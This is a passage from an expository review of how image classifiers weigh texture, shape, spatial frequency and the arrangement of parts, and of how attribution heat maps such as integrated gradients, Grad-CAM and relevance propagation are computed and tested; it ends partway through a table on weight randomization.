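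Their Semantic Degradation Index, or SDI, is meant to measure the amount removed. They describe each image by the strength of its patterns at several scales, measured with wavelets, which are short wave-like patterns. These descriptions are handcrafted, so no neural network is involved. Next they find the directions that best separate the 16 categories of unaltered images, and they place every image, altered or not, in the resulting space. If z_i is the position of image i, μ_k the mean of the n_k images in category k, and μ the mean of all images, then

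$$S_B=\sum_k n_k\lVert \mu_k-\mu\rVert^2,\qquad S_W=\sum_k\sum_{i\in k}\lVert z_i-\mu_k\rVert^2,\qquad J=\frac{S_B}{S_W}$$

J is high when the categories lie far apart and the images within each category lie close together. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to S_W to avoid dividing by zero.) The index is

$$\mathrm{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

In an invented example with one dimension and two photographs per category, the cats lie at 0 and 2 and the dogs at 8 and 10. The category means are 1 and 9 and the overall mean is 5, so S_B = 2×4² + 2×4² = 64. Each photograph is 1 away from its category mean, so S_W = 4×1² = 4 and J = 64/4 = 16. If blurring moves the cats to 1 and 3 and the dogs to 7 and 9, S_B falls to 2×3² + 2×3² = 36, S_W stays at 4, and J falls to 9. The SDI is then 1 − 9/16, or about 0.44.

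Another alteration could produce the same SDI by spreading out the photographs within each category. If the means stayed at 1 and 9 but every photograph ended up 1.33 away from its category mean, S_W would rise to about 7.1 and J would again be 9. Two alterations with the same SDI therefore reduce separation in this space equally, but they can do so in different ways.

Jiang and colleagues built a set of 800 photographs following the procedure of Burgert and colleagues, but replaced the main alterations. They weakened texture with Gaussian blur, which averages neighbouring pixels whatever their colour, and weakened shape with grid distortion, which stretches and squeezes parts of the photograph. They rejected patch shuffling because it creates artificial borders and mixes pieces of the object with the background.

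The table shows the percentage of accuracy that the five convolutional networks retained at one setting of each alteration, before any matching by SDI.

| Network | Blur | Grid distortion | Grayscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64 | 72 | 88 |
| ConvNeXt | 64 | 75 | 90 |
| EfficientNet | 75 | 73 | 94 |
| InceptionV3 | 67 | 70 | 90 |
| MobileNetV4 | 71 | 72 | 95 |

Jiang and colleagues then varied the strength of both alterations and compared results at similar SDI values. All five convolutional networks retained less accuracy under blur than under distortion. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, at least under these two alterations. Five vision transformers generally retained more accuracy than the convolutional networks, averaging about 84 percent under both blur and distortion at the settings in the table.

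### Why the rankings disagree

Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to matching, but they also changed the alterations. Even without matching, four of the five networks in the table lose more to blur than to distortion, and matching by SDI changed the order only for EfficientNet. The new alterations may therefore explain much of the reversal. Jiang and colleagues did not test patch shuffling or the bilateral filter in their comparison, so we don't know whether the ranking by Burgert and colleagues would hold with matching.

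Blur is also a poor way to isolate texture, because it softens contours. Gradient correlation is one measure of this softening. It compares the changes in brightness at each position in the original and altered images, and equals 1 if the image is unaltered. Jiang and colleagues measured 0.57 for their blur, while Burgert and colleagues measured 0.86 for the bilateral filter. Some of the accuracy lost under blur may therefore come from damage to shape.

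For grid distortion, gradient correlation was only 0.015, but a score this close to zero doesn't necessarily mean that almost no shape remained. Jiang and colleagues show that moving a photograph sideways by five pixels sharply lowers its shape scores, although the object looks the same. Distortion also moves contours, and it bends them, but a bent wheel rim is still a continuous curve, so a network that detects short pieces of contour might still recognize the wheel.

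Both sets of results would fit a network that depends on fine local contours. Shuffling cuts these contours and blur softens them, while the bilateral filter mostly preserves them and distortion may preserve many of them, though bent. A ResNet-50 retained 28 percent under shuffling and 64 percent under blur, compared with 80 percent under the bilateral filter and 72 percent under distortion. This explanation is a conjecture, because the figures come from different studies and different sets of weights.

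SDI measures how well wavelet descriptions separate the categories, but a trained network may use quite different information. If distortion scrambles the wavelet descriptions but leaves intact the information the network uses, SDI overstates the damage, and the network will seem not to need shape. Jiang and colleagues found broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, which helps to justify SDI's formula but not the choice of wavelet descriptions.

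Image size could also bias the comparison. Jiang and colleagues shrink each image to 128×128 pixels before calculating SDI, but the benchmark images are 224×224. Mild blur mostly removes fine detail that would not survive the shrinking anyway, so SDI would understate how much the networks lose. The clean score is probably also too high, because the same 800 photographs were used both to find the best directions and to measure the separation along them. Some of that separation will be due to chance patterns in these photographs, and almost any alteration would reduce it.

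### Altered images are unfamiliar

Suppressing a cue, for example by shuffling or blurring a photograph, also makes the image unlike most of those in training. Some of the lost accuracy may come from this unfamiliarity rather than the missing cue.

Burgert and colleagues tested this for patch shuffling. They took the two-pixel-wide borders between the shuffled patches and laid them over the original photograph, so it looks like an intact photograph behind a thin grid. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, with only the grid lines added and with the patches shuffled.

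| Grid | ResNet-50, lines only | ResNet-50, shuffled | ConvNeXtV2, lines only | ConvNeXtV2, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 95 | 92 | 99 | 98 |
| 4×4 | 81 | 55 | 96 | 86 |
| 8×8 | 54 | 7 | 91 | 35 |

The lines of the 8×8 grid cover only about an eighth of the picture, yet they reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-50 with basic training by almost half. Shuffling reduced it much more, so the lines can't explain the whole effect. But we can't find the effect of shape by subtracting one loss from the other, because the lines also interrupt some contours, and the lines and the shuffling might each make the network mislabel the same photograph. The ConvNeXtV2 results are easier to interpret because the lines barely affected this network, but it lost most of its accuracy when the patches moved.

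Neither study describes a similar control for blur or filtering, and one is hard to think of because smoothing creates no separate artefact that could be added to the original image. Training a network on smoothed images would make them familiar but would also change the network, the same drawback as retraining after an ablation.

### Describing images by spatial frequency

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as shape or texture. Researchers can avoid both terms by describing images in terms of spatial frequency. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, and a wave's frequency is the number of cycles it completes across the image. Low frequencies capture broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies capture fine detail. Shape doesn't correspond neatly to low frequencies, or texture to high ones, since a sharp outline contains high frequencies and a zebra's broad stripes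 contain low ones.

Gaussian blur has a simple description in these terms. If its width is σ pixels, it multiplies the strength of a wave with f cycles per pixel by

$$H(f)=e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$$

For their table, Jiang and colleagues used a blur with σ = 2, which weakens hairs and thin contours alike. In an image 224 pixels wide, a wave with 14 cycles across the image keeps about 73 percent of its strength, one with 28 cycles keeps 29 percent, and one with 56 cycles keeps less than 1 percent.

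Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency part, which contains the frequencies up to a cutoff, and a high-frequency part, which contains the rest. They show eight photographs that a ResNet-18 labelled correctly from the high-frequency part alone and wrongly from the low-frequency part alone. To a person, the low-frequency part looks almost the same as the original, while the high-frequency part is barely visible. These examples show that high frequencies can decide a label, but eight selected photographs can't show how often that happens.

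The same study trained networks on only one of the two parts and tested them on complete images. Guessing would give 10 percent accuracy, and a network trained on complete images reached 86 percent.

| Cutoff r | Trained on low frequencies (%) | Trained on high frequencies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62 | 20 |
| 8 | 72 | 9 |
| 12 | 75 | 10 |
| 16 | 77 | 13 |

The networks trained on high frequencies labelled 94 to 99 percent of their training images correctly but did little better than chance on complete images. Wang and Wu's team infers that low frequencies generalize much better. But part of the gap may arise because complete images contain strong low frequencies, which were absent from the networks' training images and could disrupt the labels even if the high frequencies were informative. Testing the networks on new images filtered in the same way as the training images would be a fairer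 test of how informative the high frequencies are.

Classifiers can recognise some ImageNet classes from very few frequencies. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) searched for the small set of frequencies that best supports each class. Its algorithm tries random selections of 60 percent of the spectrum, keeps those that give the class the lowest loss, and repeats the process within them at a finer scale. After six rounds, about 5 percent of the frequencies (0.6⁶) remain. A ResNet-18 correctly labelled 94 percent of the "window screen" photographs when they contained only these frequencies, and 66 percent when they were complete.

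This result shows that an altered image can be easier to classify than the original, but it is weaker evidence that the network recognizes window screens by these frequencies. An image built from a few frequencies tends to look striped, and a striped image may resemble a window screen whatever was in the original photograph. The score counts only photographs of window screens, so it cannot show whether the network also labels filtered photographs of other things as window screens.

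"Window screen" was also the only class to pass the strictest threshold, and for many other classes the selected frequencies gave almost no correct labels. Networks generally did better on classes with such frequency shortcuts than on other classes when the test images kept their texture. They did worse on the shortcut classes when the images were paintings, cartoons or toys. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio conclude that most of the shortcuts correspond to textures.

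### Noise in one band at a time

Researchers can also mask frequencies with noise instead of removing them. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) tested 14 people and 76 networks this way in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*. They converted 1,100 ImageNet photographs to low-contrast grey and added noise in one of seven frequency bands, each an octave wide (its highest frequency is double its lowest). For each band, they found how much noise cut accuracy to 50 percent. A curve fitted to the seven results shows which band is most sensitive to noise and how wide the sensitive range is.

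People were sensitive to a range only one octave wide, at about 28 to 56 cycles per image. The networks' ranges were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, so the highest frequency in each was roughly 5 to 60 times the lowest. Noise coarser or finer than the human range, which people could ignore, made the networks fail.

Noise raises the same difficulty as grid lines. It hides information, but it may also activate units that detect fine patterns, which could make a network fail even if it never used the hidden frequencies. Subramanian and colleagues note that adding noise and removing frequencies give different results even in people.

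Networks with narrower ranges chose by shape more often in the cue-conflict test, and three properties of the fitted curve together accounted for 51 percent of the differences in shape bias between networks. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of frequency more directly in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* by blurring the test images without retraining the networks. Their main example was a large CLIP transformer, whose shape bias rose steadily from 0.60 as the blur increased. Its errors also became more like people's, with agreement rising from 0.28 to 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means that two observers make errors on exactly the same images. Cue preference thus depends partly on how much fine detail reaches the network, although the clearest evidence comes from a transformer.

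Another way to measure sensitivity is to calculate the smallest disturbance that makes a network fail and see which frequencies that disturbance contains. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, found that these disturbances have little power at the lowest frequencies and more towards the high ones for ordinary convolutional networks. In the noise experiment, the networks' range was centred on fairly low frequencies. The two methods may give different results because one uses random noise and the other uses a pattern designed for a particular network and photograph. Neither directly measures which frequencies the network uses in an unaltered photograph.

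Shao and colleagues also tested whether sensitivity to a more human range of frequencies makes networks harder to fool. Among networks trained to match recordings of human brain activity, those most sensitive to the 28-to-56-cycle band were also the most robust, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But training networks directly to favour that band did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. Training them to favour low frequencies helped only modestly, even though it shifted their sensitivity much further than brain matching had. A network's frequency sensitivity can therefore be a by-product of some other property that makes it robust.

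## Do they use the arrangement of parts?

A classifier could recognize a bicycle by how its wheels, frame and saddle are arranged, or it could detect such parts anywhere in the picture and add up the evidence. The parts alone may often be enough, since a ResNet-50 gave most photographs the same label after Burgert and colleagues cut them into nine pieces and shuffled the pieces. That leaves open whether the arrangement affects the label when the parts alone are not enough to decide it.

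### A classifier that can only count

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019), Brendel and Bethge built networks that can only add up local evidence. Their BagNets are ResNet-50s in which 1×1 convolutions take the place of most of the 3×3 ones. A 1×1 convolution does not widen the receptive field, so each unit in the last convolutional layer responds to a square only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. Even the largest square covers only about 2 percent of the photograph. Leaving out a constant, the score for class c is

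$$z_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} w_c\cdot h(x_p)$$

where x_p is one of N overlapping patches, h(x_p) is the list of 2,048 features that the network computes from that patch, and w_c holds the weights for class c. Each patch contributes the same evidence wherever it lies and whatever surrounds it.

A standard ResNet-50 also averages its features over all positions and then takes a weighted sum, so its formula has the same form but a different h. Unlike in a BagNet, the features at one position in a ResNet-50 can depend on the whole photograph, for example on whether a second wheel stands to the right of the first. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five loose wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a real bicycle.

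The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and how closely each BagNet's class scores correlated with those of a VGG-16. Doshi and colleagues measured the top-1 figures later, and the top-5 figure for 9-pixel patches comes from the cue-conflict study by Geirhos and colleagues.

| Patch width (pixels) | Top-5 accuracy (%) | Top-1 accuracy (%) | Correlation with VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 70.0 | 41.4 | 0.70 |
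| 17 | 80.5 | 55.1 | 0.79 |
| 33 | 87.6 | 61.3 | 0.88 |

The BagNet with 17-pixel patches was about as accurate as a single AlexNet (the winning entry of 2012 combined several). BagNets often recognize the tench, a large fish, by patches showing fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera.

### How closely do ordinary networks resemble BagNets?

A correlation of 0.88 doesn't show that two classifiers use the same features, because any two good classifiers will give a photograph of a bicycle a high "bicycle" score even if their features differ. Brendel and Bethge therefore ran more specific tests. In one, an algorithm turned photographs into textures that kept many local patterns but lost the layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 percent on the photographs to 79.4 percent on the textures, although people find many of these images hard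 to recognize. This result covers only VGG, because the algorithm does not work for ResNets, for reasons nobody fully understands.

Another test measured whether distant parts of a photograph affect the score independently. Let δ_i be the change that covers square i with its average colour. If the squares are far enough apart, a BagNet satisfies

$$z(x)-z\Big(x+\sum_i\delta_i\Big)=\sum_i\big[z(x)-z(x+\delta_i)\big]$$

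so covering all the squares together costs as much as the separate losses added up. Suppose that covering either wheel of a bicycle lowers a BagNet's score by 3. Covering both then lowers it by 6. A network that rewards only a correctly placed pair of wheels might lose 5 for either wheel and still only 5 for both.

Brendel and Bethge covered parts making up about a quarter of each image. They correlated the drop in the class score when all the parts were covered together with the sum of the drops when each part was covered alone. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more. The correlation is a lenient test of whether parts contribute independently, because it would equal 1 even if the joint drop were always half the sum of the separate drops.

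Researchers also covered the 100 small squares that a BagNet rated most important, about an eighth of the picture. When the 33-pixel BagNet chose the squares, VGG-16's average probability for its leading class fell to 0.19, and ResNet-152's fell to 0.39. Standard networks therefore depend on many of the same parts of an image as BagNets, but the deeper ones depend on them less.

Small patches are enough to label most ImageNet photographs, but a network that receives the whole picture may also use features that span a wider area. The 33-pixel BagNet's top-1 accuracy is about 15 points lower than a ResNet-50's, and wider features could well explain part of that gap. Brendel and Bethge claim only that many networks follow a strategy similar to BagNet's "at least in part".

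### Silhouettes and broken outlines

Psychologists have tested more directly whether networks can recognize an object by its overall shape. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) gave AlexNet and VGG-19 pictures that showed an object's shape clearly but not its usual surface. VGG-19's top five labels included the right one for 2 of 20 glass figurines and 2 of 40 outline drawings. AlexNet's included it for none of the figurines and one of the drawings. Both networks did much better on 40 solid black silhouettes, where VGG-19 got 20 right and AlexNet got 15.

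The failure on outline drawings is weak evidence that networks ignore shape. When Baker and colleagues replaced the 40 silhouettes with outlines of the same overall shapes, the number of correct answers fell from 20 to 3. But thin black lines on white are themselves a problem for the networks. VGG-19 included "envelope" among its top five labels for 19 of the original drawings. Filling the silhouettes in red instead of black also cut the number of correct answers, from 20 to 9.

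In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (2016), Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck had already found that networks could label silhouettes with about 40 percent accuracy, and concluded that networks trained on photographs develop a human-like sensitivity to shape. Baker and colleagues found a similar success rate but suspected that the networks were relying on short stretches of contour. For instance, VGG-19's labels for a bear drawn with straightened edges included "warplane" and "studio couch", which share straight edges with the drawing but not its overall form.

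To test this, researchers took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had labelled correctly and altered each in two ways. One version rearranged the object's parts but kept most of the local contours. The other kept the overall shape but gave it a sawtooth edge. Ten people named the rearranged objects, and another ten named the sawtooth ones. The human scores for whole silhouettes come from 24 other objects in the first of these tests.

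| Silhouettes | VGG-19 (label in top five) | People, one second | People, unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 6 of 6 | 97% | 95% |
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% | 37% |
| Sawtooth edge | 0 of 6 | 92% | 97% |

The contrast with people is striking, but six silhouettes are very few, and the way they were selected favours the hypothesis. If VGG-19 recognizes only silhouettes with distinctive parts, the ones it labels correctly are exactly those it should still recognize after rearrangement. Rearrangement did have some effect, since whole silhouettes received, on average, more than twice the probability that rearranged ones did. The sawtooth edge removes the original contour but also adds misleading detail, and VGG-19 often labelled the jagged shapes as curly-haired dogs. The experiment cannot establish Baker and colleagues' conclusion that these networks "do not appear to represent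 global shape at all".

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, made a larger change to the arrangement while leaving local contours almost intact. They cut animal silhouettes horizontally, flipped one half left to right and rejoined the halves. People recognized these "Frankenstein" animals less well than whole ones, while the networks did about equally well on both. Doshi and colleagues object that the flip changes little if the animal is symmetrical. Each half also stays in one piece, so the experiment tests only whether the relation between the halves matters. A network could still use the arrangement of ears, eyes and snout within a head.

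The conference abstract *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase of shape features* reports that people are much more sensitive than networks to the gradual variations along a contour that give an object its overall form. In a second abstract, *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, people and networks had to identify objects from broken-up contours, with 12 possible answers. Most networks did only slightly better than chance, while people got roughly 20 to 80 percent right, depending on how fragmented the picture was. Some networks struggled even with unbroken contours, so the unfamiliar drawing style probably accounts for part of the gap.

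### Scrambling features instead of pixels

Rearranging a picture can damage its parts and create new edges. In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (2023), Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck avoided this by scrambling the network's internal features instead of the picture.

Farahat and colleagues trained base networks whose last convolutional units had receptive fields 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels wide. They then froze each base network, removed its classifier and trained a follow-up network on its feature maps. The follow-up network can combine features from across the whole image. Any gain in accuracy could come from the arrangement of the features or from the extra layers, so they also trained two further versions of it. One used only 1×1 convolutions, which add depth but cannot combine different positions. The other received the features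 in a scrambled order that stayed fixed throughout training, so neighbours on the map came from unrelated parts of the image.

The experiment used ImageNet, photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and hand-drawn sketches of 125 kinds of object. With the features in their proper places, the follow-up network helped a great deal on sketches when the base network had small receptive fields, but much less on the two sets of photographs. The 1×1 version brought only slight gains. The scrambled version brought no gain on photographs. On sketches it brought a reduced gain, and only for the two smallest receptive field sizes. Convolutional networks can therefore learn to use the arrangement of features, especially when the images have no texture.

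Farahat and colleagues also trained follow-up networks on properly ordered features and scrambled the features only at test time. Accuracy fell most on sketches and least on the animal photographs. Swapping features only between neighbouring positions reduced accuracy much less.

The effect of scrambling varied widely among ImageNet classes. For each class, the researchers divided the F1 score after scrambling by the score before it. (F1 is high if the network finds most members of a class and rarely gives other images that label.) With the 11-pixel base network, the ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.91. Scrambling hardly affected classes such as rapeseed, brain coral and zebra, while water tower, electric locomotive and horse cart were among the most affected. An average over all classes therefore doesn't show that the network relies on the arrangement of parts for some classes and largely does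 without it for others.

Even on sketches, widening the base network's receptive fields beyond 47 by 47 pixels, about 4 percent of the image, had a limited effect. Farahat and colleagues conclude that networks use the arrangement of parts to build features of intermediate size but not to represent the whole object. They suggest that these features work best for classification because tiny ones occur in too many classes and very large ones are missing from some members of a class.

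They also searched for the smallest crop of each image that a network still labelled correctly. Starting with the whole image, they repeatedly took a crop 75 percent as wide and high and enlarged it to full size. Networks with wide receptive fields could correctly label smaller crops than networks with narrow ones, which suggests that they had learned more distinctive parts. But even when a crop is enough for the correct label, the network may also use the rest of the image. A network can also label a crop correctly by luck. After ten steps, a crop is only about 13 pixels wide, yet the networks still labelled many animal photographs correctly because these belonged to the classes that the networks tend to choose when they cannot identify anything.

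### The same pieces, two animals

A stricter test uses pictures whose parts fit two objects equally well. Doshi and colleagues made 72 pairs of such pictures, called visual anagrams. Both pictures in a pair consist of the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, say, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise, generated the pieces. At each step it made a prediction for each arrangement, and the algorithm combined the two predictions.

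The score counts a pair only if the network labels both pictures correctly:

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{(1)})=y_i^{(1)}\ \text{and}\ f(x_i^{(2)})=y_i^{(2)}\big]$$

Here f(x) is the network's label, y is the correct one, and the bracket is 1 if both labels in a pair are correct and 0 otherwise. A network that labels both pictures in a pair "wolf" gets one right but scores 0 for that pair. With nine animals to choose from, random guessing scores about 1 percent.

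| Network | Type | Training | Pairs correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9, 17 and 33 pixels | convolutional | labels | 3, 1 and 6 |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | labels | 17 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | labels | 24 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | transformer | images without labels | 61 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | transformer | images with captions | 78 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | transformer | images with captions | 78 |

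The best of the 86 networks came close to the human anagram score. ImageNet accuracy does not explain the differences between networks, since the ViT-B/16 trained on labels and the SigLIP network have almost the same top-1 accuracy (76 and 75 percent) but different anagram scores. Stylized training and adversarial training both raised shape bias but made little difference to the anagram score.

A network can score low for reasons other than ignoring how parts are arranged. The anagrams look like black paintings on grey, which is unusual for ImageNet. A network that named each picture correctly 41 percent of the time, independently of the other picture in its pair, would get 17 percent of the pairs right, the same as ResNet-50. Some of ResNet-50's errors may therefore come from the painting style.

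A high score also doesn't prove that a network uses the arrangement of parts, because two pieces may form a new local pattern where they meet, such as an eye, that identifies the animal. Doshi and colleagues argue that the BagNets' near-chance scores rule this out, but the scores do so only for patterns up to 33 pixels wide. Each piece is 64 pixels wide, and a network with wider receptive fields might recognize a whole head that spans two pieces without using the arrangement of the entire animal.

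### Where the difference arises

Doshi and colleagues looked for where in a network arrangement begins to matter by comparing activations for three kinds of image pair: the same pieces forming different animals, different pieces forming the same animal, and different pieces forming different animals. In ResNet-50, pairs made of the same pieces had the most similar activations in every layer, and showing the same animal raised the similarity only slightly, at the very end of the network. In EVA-CLIP, sharing pieces also had the larger effect in the early layers, but showing the same animal began to raise the similarity just past the middle of the network, and by the final layers sharing pieces made no difference. This comparison is better evidence about ResNet-50 than its score alone because it does not depend on the network naming the animals correctly.

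In transformers, the researchers could also alter the attention layers, which pass information between patches. In one attention block of DINOv2 at a time, they let each patch attend only to neighbours within one or two patches. The anagram score dropped sharply, especially for blocks in the middle of the network. Blocking the neighbours and leaving only more distant patches had little or no effect. Removing distant connections had less effect in the ViT-B/16 trained on labels.

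Doshi and colleagues conclude that long-range interactions make the high scores possible. They count an interaction as long-range if it spans more than two patches, or about 28 pixels, which is less than half the width of one anagram piece. Away from the edges of the image, a two-patch neighbourhood contains 13 of the 256 patches, so restricting connections to the neighbourhood removes about 95 percent of them, while blocking it removes about 5 percent. Cutting the same number of connections at random would show how much of the damage comes from the distance of the lost connections rather than their number.

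Convolutional networks have no attention connections to cut, so the intervention has no direct counterpart in ResNet-50. The layer comparison shows that ResNet-50's activations do not depend mainly on the animal at any layer, but it doesn't show which operations would have to change for them to do so.

Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) add in a later conference abstract, *When Models See Wholes*, that the high-scoring transformers retain information about position in deeper layers, while distant parts of the image modify the description of each patch. They also report that convolutional networks and transformers trained on labels both fail the anagram test, which suggests that architecture does not fully explain the results.

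### How large is a part?

Most of these results are compatible if a standard network uses the arrangement of parts over short distances and largely ignores it over long ones. Such a network would combine edges into a wheel or a snout, as the follow-up networks of Farahat and colleagues did when they improved on 11-pixel features. It would still fail most anagrams, whose pieces are 64 pixels wide, and its output would hardly change if half an animal were flipped. VGG-16's weak interactions beyond 30 pixels are also consistent with this explanation. The fit is only rough, because the studies used different networks and a 50-pixel region may contain a whole bird in one photograph and part of an ear in another.

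A simpler explanation for the difference between anagrams and shuffled photographs is that the pieces of a photograph are more distinctive. A 75-pixel piece of an ordinary photograph often shows something recognizable, such as a dog's face, so a classifier can still label the photograph correctly after shuffling. Doshi and colleagues designed the anagram pieces to fit two animals.

Researchers still disagree about whether convolutional networks have any access to global shape. ResNet-50 solved 12 of the 72 anagram pairs, compared with four for the best BagNet and about one expected from guessing. Some feature wider than 33 pixels must have helped, which could have been the overall shape or medium-sized parts that crossed the joins. Anagrams made from pieces of several sizes could separate these two explanations.

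Whether a network uses arrangement probably also depends on the labels it has to learn. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* notes that the position of the windows hardly helps to classify a building as a house, while the placement of the eyes and mouth helps to tell one face from another. ImageNet contains many classes that, like houses, can be recognized with little information about arrangement. Networks trained to recognize faces do respond to how the features are arranged, so convolution does not prevent a network from using this information.

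It is unclear whether better training would make convolutional object classifiers use the arrangement of parts that are far apart. The caption-trained networks that Doshi and colleagues describe are all transformers, so their high scores could come from the captions, the much larger image collections, attention, or a combination. Training a ResNet and a transformer on the same captioned images and testing both on anagrams would help separate these causes.

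## Can a heat map show what decided a label?

Experiments on texture, shape and arrangement show how a classifier behaves across hundreds of photographs. To find out why it labelled one photograph "dog", people usually use an attribution map, or heat map. The map gives each pixel or region a score meant to measure how much it contributed to the output, and displays the scores as colours over the photograph.

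### Four ways to score a pixel

Let S(x) be the network's score for one class on photograph x. The simplest map is the gradient,

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x)=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

which measures how fast the score would change if a pixel changed very slightly. It can overlook a pixel that matters. Suppose the score is min(x, 1) and the only pixel has the value 3. A small change leaves the score at 1, so the gradient is zero, yet setting the pixel to 0 would wipe out the score.

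Integrated gradients deals with this problem, known as saturation. The method starts from a baseline image x̄, usually black, fades in the photograph in small steps, and averages the gradients along the way:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x)=(x-\bar x)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\big)}{\partial x}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 after that, so the pixel scores 3 × 1/3 = 1. Over a whole image, the pixel scores add up to S(x) − S(x̄), a property called completeness. The choice of baseline matters because a pixel that equals the baseline always scores zero, as a dog's black fur does when the baseline is black.

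Grad-CAM scores positions in the last convolutional layer instead of pixels. If A^k is the map of channel k and Z is its number of positions, then

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad M_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

In a ResNet-50, the class score is a weighted sum of channel averages, so α_k is the class's weight for channel k divided by 49. Before the final ReLU, the map's 49 values therefore add up to the class score, apart from a constant. The map describes the network's last step exactly, but it is less reliable once software stretches it from 7×7 to cover the photograph. Each position has a receptive field wider than the whole picture, so a bright cell over a dog's ear doesn't guarantee that the evidence came from the ear.

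Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the class score and pass it back through the network. Each unit j divides its relevance R_j among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}}\,R_j$$

Here a_i is the activation of input i and w_ij is its weight. If a unit with relevance 8 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs get relevance 6 and 2. The total relevance stays the same at each step, so the pixel scores add up to the class score. Bach and colleagues point out that many different maps meet this condition. For a simple linear classifier, they show one way to divide the score that gives every input the same sign as the total, even inputs that counted against the class. Layer-wise relevance propagation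 is therefore a family of rules, and whoever makes the map chooses among them.

### The larger of two inputs

These methods can disagree with a removal experiment even when the score is as simple as max(a, b). When a = b = 1, as in the fur-or-snout classifier, removing either input alone (setting it to zero) leaves the score at 1, while removing both lowers it to 0.

The gradient has no single value here. Raising a by 0.01 raises the score by 0.01, but lowering it by 0.01 changes nothing, so software picks a value by convention. Setting a to 1.01 breaks the tie, and the gradient becomes 1 for a and 0 for b. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives a the entire 1.01, because a is the larger input at every step of the path. Yet removing a would lower the score by only 0.01, because the score would then equal b.

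All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the input, removal measures the effect of losing the input, and integrated gradients divides up the score along a chosen path. A person who asks what decided a label could mean any of the three. The answers are likely to differ when a photograph has several good cues, such as fur and a snout.

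### The horse and the source tag

Heat maps have exposed faults that accuracy figures hid. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used layer-wise relevance propagation to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher-vector model, an older design that feeds statistics of handcrafted local features to a linear classifier. They recognized horses about equally well, with an average precision of 81.6 percent for the network and 80.5 percent for the older model. (Average precision is high when a classifier ranks the photographs that show a class above those that don't.)

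The network's heat map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's map was brightest in the lower left corner, where the photograph had a small source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had such a tag, and nobody seems to have noticed for almost a decade.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of a horse photograph, and the Fisher-vector model no longer recognized the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the model labelled the car "horse". Cutting out the tag hardly affected the convolutional network's output.

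The network too had a fault, as it had learned to treat padding around a photograph as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had made photographs square by repeating the pixels at the border, and around aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue sky. They had not noticed the fault when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye, but they found it with a program that grouped similar maps. Padding the pictures differently strongly affected the network's output.

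In both cases, researchers suspected the fault from the map and confirmed it with an edited picture. These faults were unusually easy to suspect because the tag and the padding lie outside the object. If a classifier relied too heavily on a horse's brown colour, its map would highlight the horse and look sensible.

### Do the maps depend on the network?

A heat map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) show that a simple edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures much like some published heat maps. They therefore replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, working from the output back to the first layer, and compared the maps before and after. A method that explains what the network has learned should produce a different map once the learned weights are gone.

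They ran the test on InceptionV3 with ImageNet photographs and on smaller networks with pictures of digits and clothes. They tested the methods described above and also guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU.

| Method | Effect of randomizing the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Map changed |
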